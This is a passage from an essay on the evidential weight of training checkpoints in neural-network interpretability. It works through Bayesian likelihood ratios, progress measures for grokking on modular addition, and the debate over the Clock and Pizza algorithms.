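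It is fair to call an explanation that omits the training history incomplete if the question is why a network developed its mechanism, or which other networks will develop it. Biderman and colleagues make a good case that these questions are important. But the omission doesn't make the explanation wrong. Geiger and colleagues wrote their matching network by hand, so it has no training history, and their account of its algorithm is correct. Saphra doesn't claim that such explanations are wrong, since she accepts that researchers can learn some things from a finished model alone. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, calls training dynamics central to the kind of thing language models are, but he also favours seeking more than one kind of explanation.

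The weak claim is correct, but it applies directly only to explanations that include a claim about the past, such as "this model is just a slower run", which checkpoints can refute. An explanation of how the finished network works can contradict the training record only with a further assumption. For example, suppose someone says that a particular head produces an ability, and the checkpoints show the ability appearing long before the head did anything relevant. This counts against the explanation only if the network used the same mechanism throughout, and it may have switched to the head later. A researcher would have to ablate the head in the finished network to find out.

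## The view that training history is evidence to be weighed

A third position, between these two, gives the training record the same standing as an ablation result. The record doesn't determine which explanation is correct, and a good explanation need not mention it. But the record supports whichever explanation makes it more probable, and the support is stronger when the difference in probability is larger.

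### The odds rule

The odds of one explanation against another are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. If a team is three times as likely to win a match as to lose it, and draws are impossible, its odds of winning are 3 to 1 and its probability of winning is 3/4. For two rival explanations A and B, and an observed history E, the rule is

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

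where P(A | E) means the probability of A given E. In words, the new odds equal the old odds times the ratio of how probable each explanation makes the observed history. Statisticians call the first ratio on the right, P(E | A) / P(E | B), the likelihood ratio. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives it along with several relatives.

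Suppose explanation A is that a certain attention head produces a model's ability to continue repeated phrases, and explanation B is that other components produce it and the head is a by-product. The checkpoints show the head forming shortly before the ability improves. This pattern has a probability of 0.8 if A is true and 0.4 if B is true, because many parts of the network change around then anyway. Someone who thought A and B equally likely should now think A twice as likely as B. Someone who thought B four times as likely as A should now think B only twice as likely. If the pattern also has a probability of 0.8 under B, perhaps because nearly everything in this network changes at once, then it favours neither explanation, even if the plot looks striking.

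Not finding the pattern would have been stronger evidence than finding it. The probability of not finding it is 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B, so even odds would have become 3 to 1 in favour of B.

I made these numbers up. Real ones are hard to get because nobody can yet calculate how probable a training record is under a given mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* suggests using bounds when exact values aren't available. If both sides accept that the ratio is between 1.5 and 3, then even odds become odds of between 1.5 to 1 and 3 to 1. That is enough to show that the evidence favours A but is far from settling the matter.

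According to the same entry, evidence usually bears on a hypothesis only together with background claims. A blood test helps with a diagnosis because doctors know how each disorder affects the blood. For checkpoints, one such claim is that the network used the same mechanism throughout training. Suppose this claim has an even chance of being true, and that A gives the pattern a probability of 0.4 if it is false. Then A's overall probability for the pattern is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. The possibility that the head took over later therefore weakens the evidence but doesn't cancel it.

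Odds of 2 to 1 also don't mean that A has a probability of 2/3 unless A and B are the only possibilities. A third explanation that nobody has thought of might fit better than either. This is a worry for neural networks because Méloux and colleagues found many explanations even for networks with only a few neurons per layer.

### Two measures from one run

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several measures from the same checkpoints can overstate the evidence, because the measures may not be independent given the mechanism. Suppose the researcher also measures how strongly the head's output affects the next token, and this rises at the same time. Taken alone, this second rise also has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B. Multiplying the two ratios would give 4 to 1.

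That calculation is valid only if the measures are independent once we assume A, and also once we assume B. Otherwise the second ratio has to use the probability of the second result *given the first*:

P(E₁ and E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A and E₁)

Both measures come from the same weights, so a single abrupt change in the weights is likely to move both. If the second measure rises 95% of the time when the first does, whether A or B is true, its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and the odds stay at 2 to 1. With ten such measures, multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would give odds of 1,024 to 1, even though all ten measures reflect the same change.

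People in other fields also often combine pieces of evidence by naively assuming independence, as Renooij (2016) notes in *Evidence Evaluation*. The paper analyses how far neglected dependencies can change the likelihood ratio.

A second training run with a different random seed helps more than a second measure because it rules out accidents of the first run, though not causes that both runs share. If the training algorithm changes its step size at step 10,000 in every run, many quantities may jump at that point, whichever explanation is true. Biderman and colleagues write that researchers can be confident in a link between a mechanism and a behaviour once they have confirmed it throughout training and across different settings. By the odds rule, the variety of settings matters most here because it makes a shared cause less likely.

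### Observation, correlation and intervention

Researchers who use the odds rule still need to know where to look for evidence with a high ratio. Saphra's essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* offers a grid for this. It divides evidence into observational (someone watches a phenomenon), correlational (the phenomenon varies naturally across a population) and causal (something intervenes on it). Each kind can come from finished systems or from their development.

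Saphra's example is the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose eggs have swirls, speckles and colours unique to each mother. European scientists assumed the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed instead that they work like watermarks, letting a prinia tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Saphra gives bird examples for four of the six combinations. The two marked as hypothetical are mine.

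| Kind of evidence | From finished systems | From development |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | The markings look like camouflage | Egg patterns are more elaborate on continents with a longer history of brood parasites |
| Correlational | A parasite's favourite hosts have more individual markings than other nesting birds | Hypothetical: across many species, those that met parasites earlier developed such markings earlier |
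| Causal | Hypothetical: a bird whose eggs someone has repainted throws them out | Hosts that spread to islands without parasites gradually lose their markings |

The odds rule helps explain why the first observation was such weak evidence. Both hypotheses make markings on the eggs likely, so seeing markings hardly favors either one. But Swynnerton's hypothesis explains why each bird would have her own pattern, and camouflage gives no obvious reason for it.

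The island evidence is the strongest in the table. If the markings are watermarks, they should become less useful on islands without parasites. If they are camouflage, they should stay, unless the islands also lack egg predators. The evidence from continents is weaker. Saphra suggests treating each continent as a checkpoint, with Africa and Australia late in the arms race between parasites and hosts and Europe earlier, but the continents differ in many other ways and aren't stages in the history of one population.

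Like the example of the cuckoo's host, this one is about why a trait evolved, so it may make developmental evidence seem more useful than it is for deciding which mechanism a network uses now.

Saphra would reply that tests on finished networks also have problems. A network might rely on some heads early in training and later stop using them, after the rest of the network has adjusted to their presence. Removing them could then cause damage even though the finished network no longer relies on them for the task. Damage would be likely whether the heads perform the task or are left over from earlier in training, so ablation can't show which is true. Saphra uses the grid to assess heads that track grammar, for which comparing finished models and experimenting on training gave quite different impressions.

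### Why it helps to predict first

The odds rule contains no term for when somebody thought of an explanation. If the observed pattern has a probability of 0.8 under A, that probability is the same whether the researcher proposed A before or after looking at the checkpoints. John Maynard Keynes concluded in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He thought people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason provides the extra support.

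The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* surveys several answers from philosophers. The most relevant here is Deborah Mayo's view that a hypothesis gains support from passing a test it would probably have failed if it were false. She discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. It found some high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance.

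A training record gives researchers many chances to find a coincidence. Suppose someone tracks 20 quantities unrelated to an ability, and each has a 5% chance of jumping when the ability appears. If the quantities are independent, the chance that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Quantities from one run usually aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but searching many of them would still generally make a coincidence more likely. A jump is therefore stronger evidence of a connection if the researcher named that quantity in advance than if they found it by searching all 20.

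Researchers can also fit an explanation to the evidence by adjusting part of it. John Worrall's example is the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate the wavelength from the bright and dark fringes in an experiment, but those fringes then don't support the wave theory itself, because physicists used them to fill in the missing number. If the theory with that number correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, that result does support it.

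Researchers studying checkpoints often have to decide how strongly a head must copy before it counts as having formed. If they choose the threshold so that the head forms just when the ability appears, the match in timing is no evidence that the two are linked. A match in a new run with the same threshold is evidence of a link, because the threshold was not chosen to fit that run.

Explanations fitted afterwards can still be well supported. A claim about a class's average test score is built entirely from the data, and it could hardly be wrong. Marc Lange makes a related point with coin flips. Someone who correctly predicts 99 apparently random flips seems to know something, while someone who recites them afterwards doesn't. But if the flips alternate strictly between heads and tails, both people have about equally good grounds for predicting the hundredth. So a simple explanation with nothing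 to adjust loses less support when it is proposed after the data are seen.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) shows how to separate the two in practice. The researchers wanted to know whether a checkpoint responds the same way when perturbed twice, and whether different checkpoints differ by more than the noise. They developed their methods on five pairs of training runs and fixed a mechanical rule for selecting checkpoints before training ten new pairs, from which the rule picked 114 checkpoints. The responses were highly reproducible. Later analyses pool the old and new runs, and the researchers acknowledge that these are not an independent replication.

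Biderman and colleagues praise the response to one null result. The researchers who built the Pythia models, Biderman among them, predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. Their first experiments suggested that order made no difference, but researchers refined their methods instead of abandoning the idea, and later work with the better methods supported the prediction. The praise is reasonable, but researchers who improve their methods only when a prediction fails will tend to confirm whatever they predicted.

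### Where the three views disagree

People who hold the first two views can grant each other a good deal, so the disagreements that matter are about how much particular kinds of developmental evidence are worth:

1. A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly during training and precedes a sudden change in behaviour. If researchers derive one from a proposed mechanism, does its smooth change confirm the mechanism? It depends on whether a wrong mechanism would have been likely to produce an equally good measure.
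2. Can progress measures decide between two algorithms for the same task? They can only if the algorithms lead to different expectations about training.
3. When a structure and an ability appear together, how strongly does this link them? The answer depends on what else changed at the time.
4. If preventing a structure from forming also prevents an ability, does the finished network use that structure? It might have needed the structure only in order to learn.
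5. Some researchers identify stages of training from the shape of the loss around the network's weights. Do these stages correspond to changes of mechanism?
6. If a mechanism fades or takes on a new role, does knowing about its past help to explain the finished network, or does it mislead?
7. Networks often learn simple patterns before complex ones. Does the order of learning show which mechanism a network ends up with, or could several mechanisms share the same order?

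## Whether a progress measure confirms the mechanism it came from

A network's accuracy on unseen data can stay near chance for thousands of training steps and then jump. Unlike the accuracy curve, a progress measure can show whether anything relevant happened inside the network before the jump. Researchers often build these measures from an account of the network's mechanism, but a measure that rises or falls smoothly doesn't necessarily support that account.

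### Hidden progress on parity problems

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced progress measures for sparse parity, a task where the input is a string of bits and the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of bits in a small hidden subset are 1. If three of 40 bits matter, there are 9,880 possible subsets. A network that has found two of the three still can't beat a coin flip, because the answer also depends on the third bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So its loss and error can stay flat while it gets closer to the solution. The researchers argued from theory that training gradually amplifies the right solution, and then defined a measure of that progress.

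In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to completion, worked out its mechanism, and used that mechanism to build measures they could apply to earlier checkpoints.

### Addition modulo 113

Their network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs. The researchers trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the pairs, and tested it on the rest. They ran 40,000 epochs, each a single step on all the training pairs, with weight decay set to 1. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

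The finished network places the numbers on circles of different frequencies, like the networks that Ding and colleagues studied. On the circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, which is the network's table of values for each input token, supplies the coordinates cos α and sin α, where α = w_k a is the angle of a. It also supplies cos β and sin β, where β = w_k b is the angle of b.
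2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the coordinates of the sum, using the rules cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.
3. For each possible answer c, at the angle γ = w_k c, the output layers compute cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ. This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds these values over several frequencies. The total for each c is its score, or logit, and the highest score wins.

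This can be checked by hand with 12 in place of 113 and k = 1, so that each hour on a clock face is 30 degrees. To add 4 and 10, we use their angles, 120° and 300°, which have coordinates (−0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.5)(0.5) − (0.866)(−0.866) = 0.5 and a sine of (0.866)(0.5) + (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0.866, which is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. In step 3, the answer 2 scores (0.5)(0.5) + (0.866)(0.866) = 1. The answer 3 scores 0.866, and the answer 8, which is opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

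With 113 numbers, a single frequency gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and about 0.01 for the wrong one. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, so the network needs a third frequency to rule it out.

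This network relied on five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. They tested their account on the finished network in several ways:

- They replaced the logits with a weighted sum of the cosines from step 3 at the five key frequencies. This explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.
- Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%.
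- They removed the ten directions in the neurons' output that correspond to the sine and cosine of each key frequency. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers (about 4.73).

Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, though not the same ones.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Both measures start from the logits for all 12,769 pairs. For each possible answer, these form a 113 × 113 grid, and a Fourier transform rewrites the grid exactly as a weighted sum of waves in a and b. Each of the five key frequencies accounts for four of these waves (cosine times cosine, cosine times sine, sine times cosine and sine times sine), which makes 20 in total.

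- **Restricted loss** is the network's loss after setting every term to zero except the constant and those 20.
- **Excluded loss** is its loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies and keeping everything else.

Restricted loss measures how well a checkpoint could do using only the final network's frequencies, and excluded loss measures how well it does without them. The researchers reasoned that a memorised answer should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few would barely affect a network that had memorised the training pairs but would badly damage one that used the Fourier algorithm.

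The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Epochs | Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | falls | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | flat | flat and high | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

Test performance jumps in the third phase, after the mechanism has formed. Suppose that at epoch 6,000, on an unseen pair, the Fourier part of the network gives the right answer a lead of 3 points, while leftovers from memorisation give some wrong answer 10 points. The full network gets the pair wrong, but its restricted version gets it right. If the leftovers later shrink to 2 points, the full network gets it right too, although the Fourier part hasn't changed. Nanda and colleagues attribute the shrinking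 to weight decay, which favours the Fourier circuit because that circuit solves the task with smaller weights.

They found the same three phases in the other four networks. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 in all five, but the later phases came at different times.

### What the checkpoints add to the ablations

The two curves are good evidence about when the mechanism formed. Excluded loss rose over 8,000 epochs in which the training and test losses barely moved, which is strong evidence against any account in which the mechanism appears only at the jump. Beren Millidge had suggested that grokking might be a random walk, in which training moves among weights that fit the training data until it reaches some that generalise. If so, removing the key frequencies should have done little damage until shortly before the jump. The curves also show that the network earlier solved the training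 pairs in a different way. This would be hard to learn from the finished network because most of the memorising components had gone.

However, the curves add little to the evidence that the finished network uses the Fourier algorithm. If restricted loss had stayed high until epoch 9,400 and then fallen together with the test loss, the researchers would have concluded that the mechanism formed suddenly. They would still have had no reason to doubt that the network ended up with it, because the ablations would have come out the same. By the odds rule, a result can support an explanation only if the opposite result would have counted against it. The early fall would support the algorithm only if there were a reason to think that this algorithm forms gradually and its rivals don't.

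Restricted loss was bound to fall during training. It had to start near chance because the weights were random. It had to end low because the researchers chose the key frequencies on the basis that the finished network depends on them. Only the timing of the fall was informative.

Both measures also depend only on the logits, so two networks that produced the same logits at every checkpoint through different internal mechanisms would have identical curves. This matters for modular addition because two rival algorithms, Clock and Pizza, both place numbers on circles.

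I think a wrong account would rarely yield such clean measures. If the researchers had picked frequencies that the network doesn't use, restricted loss would have stayed high throughout training. But the ablations of the finished network had already ruled out that mistake.

### What control would test the inference

Researchers could test this by finding a second explanation that passes the same checks on the finished network and building a restricted and an excluded loss from it by the same method. They would write down the curves each explanation predicts before looking at any checkpoints, then compute all four curves on newly trained networks. If both explanations gave curves that changed smoothly and early, such curves would not be evidence for either.

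A simpler control would use no theory of the algorithm. Nearly all of the map from this network's neurons to its logits lies in ten directions, which a standard matrix decomposition would find without assuming sines or circles. Researchers could keep only those ten directions at each earlier checkpoint and plot the loss. I expect the curve would look much like restricted loss, though perhaps noisier. If so, the early fall in loss would show that part of the final output formed gradually, whatever algorithm produced it.

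Nanda and colleagues ran some partial controls. When they trained without weight decay, the network never generalised and excluded loss didn't rise, so the measure doesn't go up just because training continues. They also mention a version of excluded loss that doesn't need the finished network's frequencies. It removes each of the 56 distinct frequencies in turn and takes the largest resulting loss. They report that the curves were broadly similar but don't show them. This version avoids choosing the frequencies with hindsight, but it still depends on the assumption that the mechanism works by frequencies.

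The researchers could not use any of these measures to predict when the jump would come, and they say they have no general notion of a critical point that would let them do so. For example, the five networks all finished memorising at about the same time but generalised at different times. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour comes from researchers who analysed a finished mechanism and then looked back over saved checkpoints. They think early-warning signals need to be tested on outcomes that are not yet known before anyone can rely on them.

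### A case with almost no warning

Measures built this way don't always give a long lead. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted them to the task of deciding whether two integers have the same parity. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. They attributed the short lead to the task and did not take it as a reason to doubt the mechanism, as anyone who had checked the mechanism on the finished network would.

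Their own method detected a change much earlier. They saved the full training state at many points before generalisation. From each one, they restarted training with a slightly higher or lower weight decay, briefly held it there, restored the original setting, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. At early checkpoints, the size of the change in weight decay had no consistent relation to the size of the shift. In one example run, from around epoch 5,000, larger increases consistently made the network generalise sooner and larger decreases made it generalise later. That network didn't reach 95% test accuracy until about epoch 9,600. The same kind of pattern appeared before generalisation on all three tasks they studied, over 70 training runs.

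The network was changing in a way that mattered for generalisation thousands of epochs before the jump. But the pattern shows only that training had begun to respond to weight decay in a regular way, not that a circuit for comparing odd and even numbers was growing during that time. The late fall in restricted loss is some evidence that it wasn't.

### An objection from theory

In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that existing measures describe properties of the weights after weight decay has shrunk them, without a proof that small weights must have these properties. They studied a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and argue that weight decay spaces the number embeddings evenly, after which the upper limit on test accuracy depends on how the training pairs are distributed among all possible pairs. They think Fourier measures work because a periodic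 pattern is an indirect sign of even spacing.

They propose a simpler measure, the main embedding diff:

MED = (1/p) × Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖, summed over i from 0 to p − 1

where p is the prime, φ(i) is the embedding of the number i, and φ(p) means φ(0). This is the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, and they report that it changes almost exactly as the test loss does.

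The objection is useful because an improvement in a Fourier measure could reflect either a trigonometric algorithm or more evenly spaced embeddings, and the measure alone doesn't separate the two. But MED has a similar weakness. Weight decay shrinks embeddings, and halving every embedding also halves MED, so a fall in MED doesn't show that the spacing has become more even. Consecutive numbers also needn't be close together in a network that has learned the task. On the circle with frequency 52, one of the five key frequencies, they are almost directly opposite each other.

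MED also gives no warning if it changes at the same time as the test loss. Gu and colleagues' formal definition of a progress measure doesn't require a warning. It requires only that some rule can determine from the measure's value whether the phenomenon has happened, so test accuracy would qualify. Nanda and colleagues use a much stronger definition, in which the measure must change before the jump and have a causal link to it.

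### Measures that need no hypothesis about the algorithm

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues wrote that their measures were specific to small networks trained on one task, and that larger models would seem to need measures that don't depend on the task. Researchers have since developed several such measures.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) starts from a measure of curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. Computing this measure requires only the network and its loss. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the weights moved mostly along one direction during training. Curvature in the directions perpendicular to that path grew by a factor of between 10 and 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. When Xu suppressed the part of the gradient that pointed off the path, the network never generalised,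 but increasing the curvature didn't make it generalise any sooner. So the curvature may be a useful warning of generalisation, but it doesn't cause it by itself.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) divides a network into its final layer, which converts activations into scores, and everything before it. The paper's main measure, the critical dimension, describes how well the earlier layers separate inputs with different answers. The researchers group the activations by correct answer and project them onto a random space with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower critical dimension means the groups are easier to tell apart.

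The critical dimension was tracked on three tasks that produce grokking: addition modulo 113, sparse parity with three relevant bits out of 40, and composing two permutations of five objects. In every combination of task and architecture, part of the total drop came before test accuracy began to rise, roughly 20% to 80% of it on training inputs and 5% to 50% on unseen inputs. One existing theory holds that a network's internal features barely change until grokking begins. If that were strictly true, the critical dimension would have stayed nearly constant until then. However, 5% is not much hidden progress, and it was measured on unseen inputs, which matter most for generalisation.

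Unlike restricted loss, this measure doesn't have to improve. The researchers also applied it to an earlier example of grokking on handwritten digits, where other researchers had started from unusually large weights and trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. While test accuracy was still low, the critical dimension rose, so the groups were becoming harder to separate. The delayed improvement disappeared under standard training, and the researchers concluded that it came from the unusual training setup. Because the measure can give a negative result like this, a positive result is better evidence of hidden progress.

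Early, gradual improvement in a progress measure doesn't provide evidence for a particular algorithm. The critical dimension improved early on three tasks that call for different computations. If networks generally show early, gradual improvement before grokking, we would expect to see it whether or not the Fourier account is true, so the likelihood ratio for that observation is close to 1, and the same applies to the smoothness of restricted loss. The details of a measure built from a mechanism may still be informative. For example, the Fourier account implies that once a new network is trained, its output will depend on a few frequencies, and researchers could try to predict those frequencies from an early checkpoint. The earlier finding that frequencies with stronger initial signals are more likely to survive suggests that this is sometimes possible. Correct predictions would support the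 claim that the frequencies are real parts of the mechanism, but they would not show how the network combines them.

Measures that need no hypothesis might eventually help distinguish mechanisms too. Chou and colleagues compared how these groups of activations were arranged in MLPs and transformers trained on the same tasks. During training, the centres of the groups became more aligned with one another in MLPs and their axes less so, while the reverse happened in transformers. The researchers suggest that the two architectures learn in different ways. Testing whether they also learn different algorithms would require comparing these arrangements in networks whose algorithms are already known.

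## Whether progress measures can separate rival algorithms

Nanda and colleagues derived restricted loss from one account of how a network adds numbers modulo a prime. A rival account predicts different logits, so one can work out whether restricted loss would have behaved differently if the rival had been right.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two main algorithms, both of which start by placing the numbers on a circle. One is the Fourier algorithm, which they call the Clock because it adds the angles of the two inputs. The other, the Pizza, averages the two points, giving a point inside the circle.

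A 12-hour clock face shows how this can work. These four sums all have the answer 4:

| Sum | Angles of the inputs | Midpoint | Clock score for 4 | Pizza score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 60°, 60° | at 60°, on the circle | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 30°, 90° | at 60°, 0.866 from the centre | 1 | 0.866 |
| 6 + 10 | 180°, 300° | at 240°, 0.5 from the centre | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 + 11 | 150°, 330° | at the centre | 1 | 0 |

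The midpoints of pairs with the same sum all lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so a network can add two numbers by finding the line nearest to their midpoint.

On a circle of frequency k, let w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus. The midpoint is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, at the angle w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite. The network has to double this angle to get the angle of the answer. It can do this with ReLU neurons, which replace negative inputs with zero. Two of them can compute an absolute value, and |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. So the Pizza needs only addition and absolute values, while the Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other.

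The scores for a possible answer c are:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor weakens the Pizza algorithm because it is zero when a and b are opposite each other. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones get weak scores, so the network adds up scores from several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding of a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

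### Two diagnostics

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to the same small change in a's embedding and in b's. The Pizza only adds the embeddings, so the responses are the same and the measure is 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing a depends on b, so the responses usually differ.

The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logit of the correct answer. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In a Pizza network, the logit depends mostly on a − b, so the ratio is low. In an exact Clock, every correct answer would have the same logit and the ratio would be undefined. The measure works because real Clock networks are imperfect and their logits vary mainly with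 a + b.

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports a Pizza network that scored 99% on symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, and a Clock network that scored 33% and 0.85. The Clock network had ordinary attention, while the Pizza network's attention gave every token the same fixed weight, so it had no easy way to multiply.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many one-layer transformers that mixed the two kinds of attention, with an "attention rate" ranging from 0 (fixed weights) to 1 (ordinary attention). At a width of 128, networks changed from the Pizza to the Clock as the attention rate rose. Wider networks changed at a higher attention rate, perhaps because widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention. The transition was continuous, so some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. These results cover only the roughly 34% of one-layer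 networks that arranged the numbers in circles. They left the algorithms of the other networks for later study.

### What restricted loss would show in a Pizza network

Zhong and colleagues diagnosed finished networks and did not compute restricted loss. The calculation in this part is my own.

For each key frequency, restricted loss keeps only the parts of the logits in which a and b both vary at that frequency. The Pizza's extra factor is a sum of waves. If x = w(a − b), then

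|cos(x/2)| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos x − (4/15π) cos 2x + …

Multiplying this by cos(w(a + b − c)) gives the Pizza's logit, one term at a time:

1. The first term gives (2/π) cos(w(a + b − c)). This is the Clock's logit at about 64% of its size, and restricted loss keeps it.
2. The second term gives (2/3π) [cos(w(2a − c)) + cos(w(2b − c))]. Each of these waves depends on only one input, at double the frequency, so restricted loss removes them.
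3. In every later term, a and b vary at different frequencies, so restricted loss removes these too.

Over all values of a, b and c, the Pizza's logit has variance 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because a squared cosine averages 1/2. The part that survives has variance (2/π)² × 1/2 = 2/π², which is 8/π², or about 81%, of the total. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so this share is the same however many circles the network uses and however it weights them.

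Computing restricted loss turns the logits of an exact Pizza network into those of a Clock network with smaller scores. For each sum a + b, it averages the Pizza's logits over all pairs with that sum. The loss function is convex, so the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. An exact Pizza network's restricted loss, taken over all pairs, therefore can't be higher than its ordinary loss. So restricted loss would fall during training whether the network was learning the Clock or the Pizza.

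Excluded loss would probably rise in both cases. In a Pizza network, most of what remains after the exclusion is (4/3π) cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)), which raises the correct answer's logit only when a and b are less than a quarter of a circle apart.

However, the size of the surviving share does separate the two algorithms, since it should be about 81% for the Pizza and close to 100% for the Clock. Zhong and colleagues measured something similar on single circles of their Pizza network, where the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's small departures from the Pizza formula are enough to account for the gap between 75% and 81%. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the Clock's cosines explained 95% of the variance, which an exact Pizza network could not have produced.

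Even this test can fail, because each of the Pizza network's three main circles had a partner circle with doubled angles, which placed numbers opposite each other on the main circle close together. The partner adds −1/2 [cos(w(2a − c)) + cos(w(2b − c))] to the logits, which is the second term above with its sign reversed. If the partner had about 42% of the main circle's strength, it would cancel that term and make the logits about 99% Clock, even though the network would still not be adding angles the way the Clock does. In the finished network the partners did little, reaching only 16.7% accuracy by themselves. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they form early to help with opposite pairs and that weight decay later prunes them.

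### Whether the Clock occurs at all

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two example networks, grouped the neurons by frequency, and looked at each group's inputs before the ReLU. If attention had already added the angles, these inputs would trace a ring. In both networks they filled a disc, as they would if the network had added two points on a circle. They then trained 703 networks of each design and found that neurons in both designs tended to respond most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza.

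The researchers also recomputed both of the earlier diagnostics and found that neither always separates the two designs. They conclude that the networks are very close under all metrics, but I think this overstates their results. The statistical distance between the two designs, which would be 0 for identical distributions, was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, and they label the second a very strong difference in their table. They also found that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention receive a wave in a + b, which requires multiplication, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. Their evidence suggests that networks with ordinary attention mostly add the embeddings and multiply a little, which is closer to Zhong and colleagues' idea of a hybrid than to a pure Clock or a pure Pizza.

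If so, the 95% fit in Nanda and colleagues' network is good evidence about its logits but weaker evidence about how it computes them.

### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one procedure. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

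The numbers modulo a prime can't be split into exact cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset, a run of numbers that are neighbours on the circle of some frequency. A neuron responds when the answer is in its run. Neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so a few frequencies together rule out every wrong answer. The researchers prove that if a network uses random frequencies, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In networks trained on a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies closely fitted a logarithmic curve. With a modulus of 66, which does have exact cosets, networks tended to use the frequencies that produce them.

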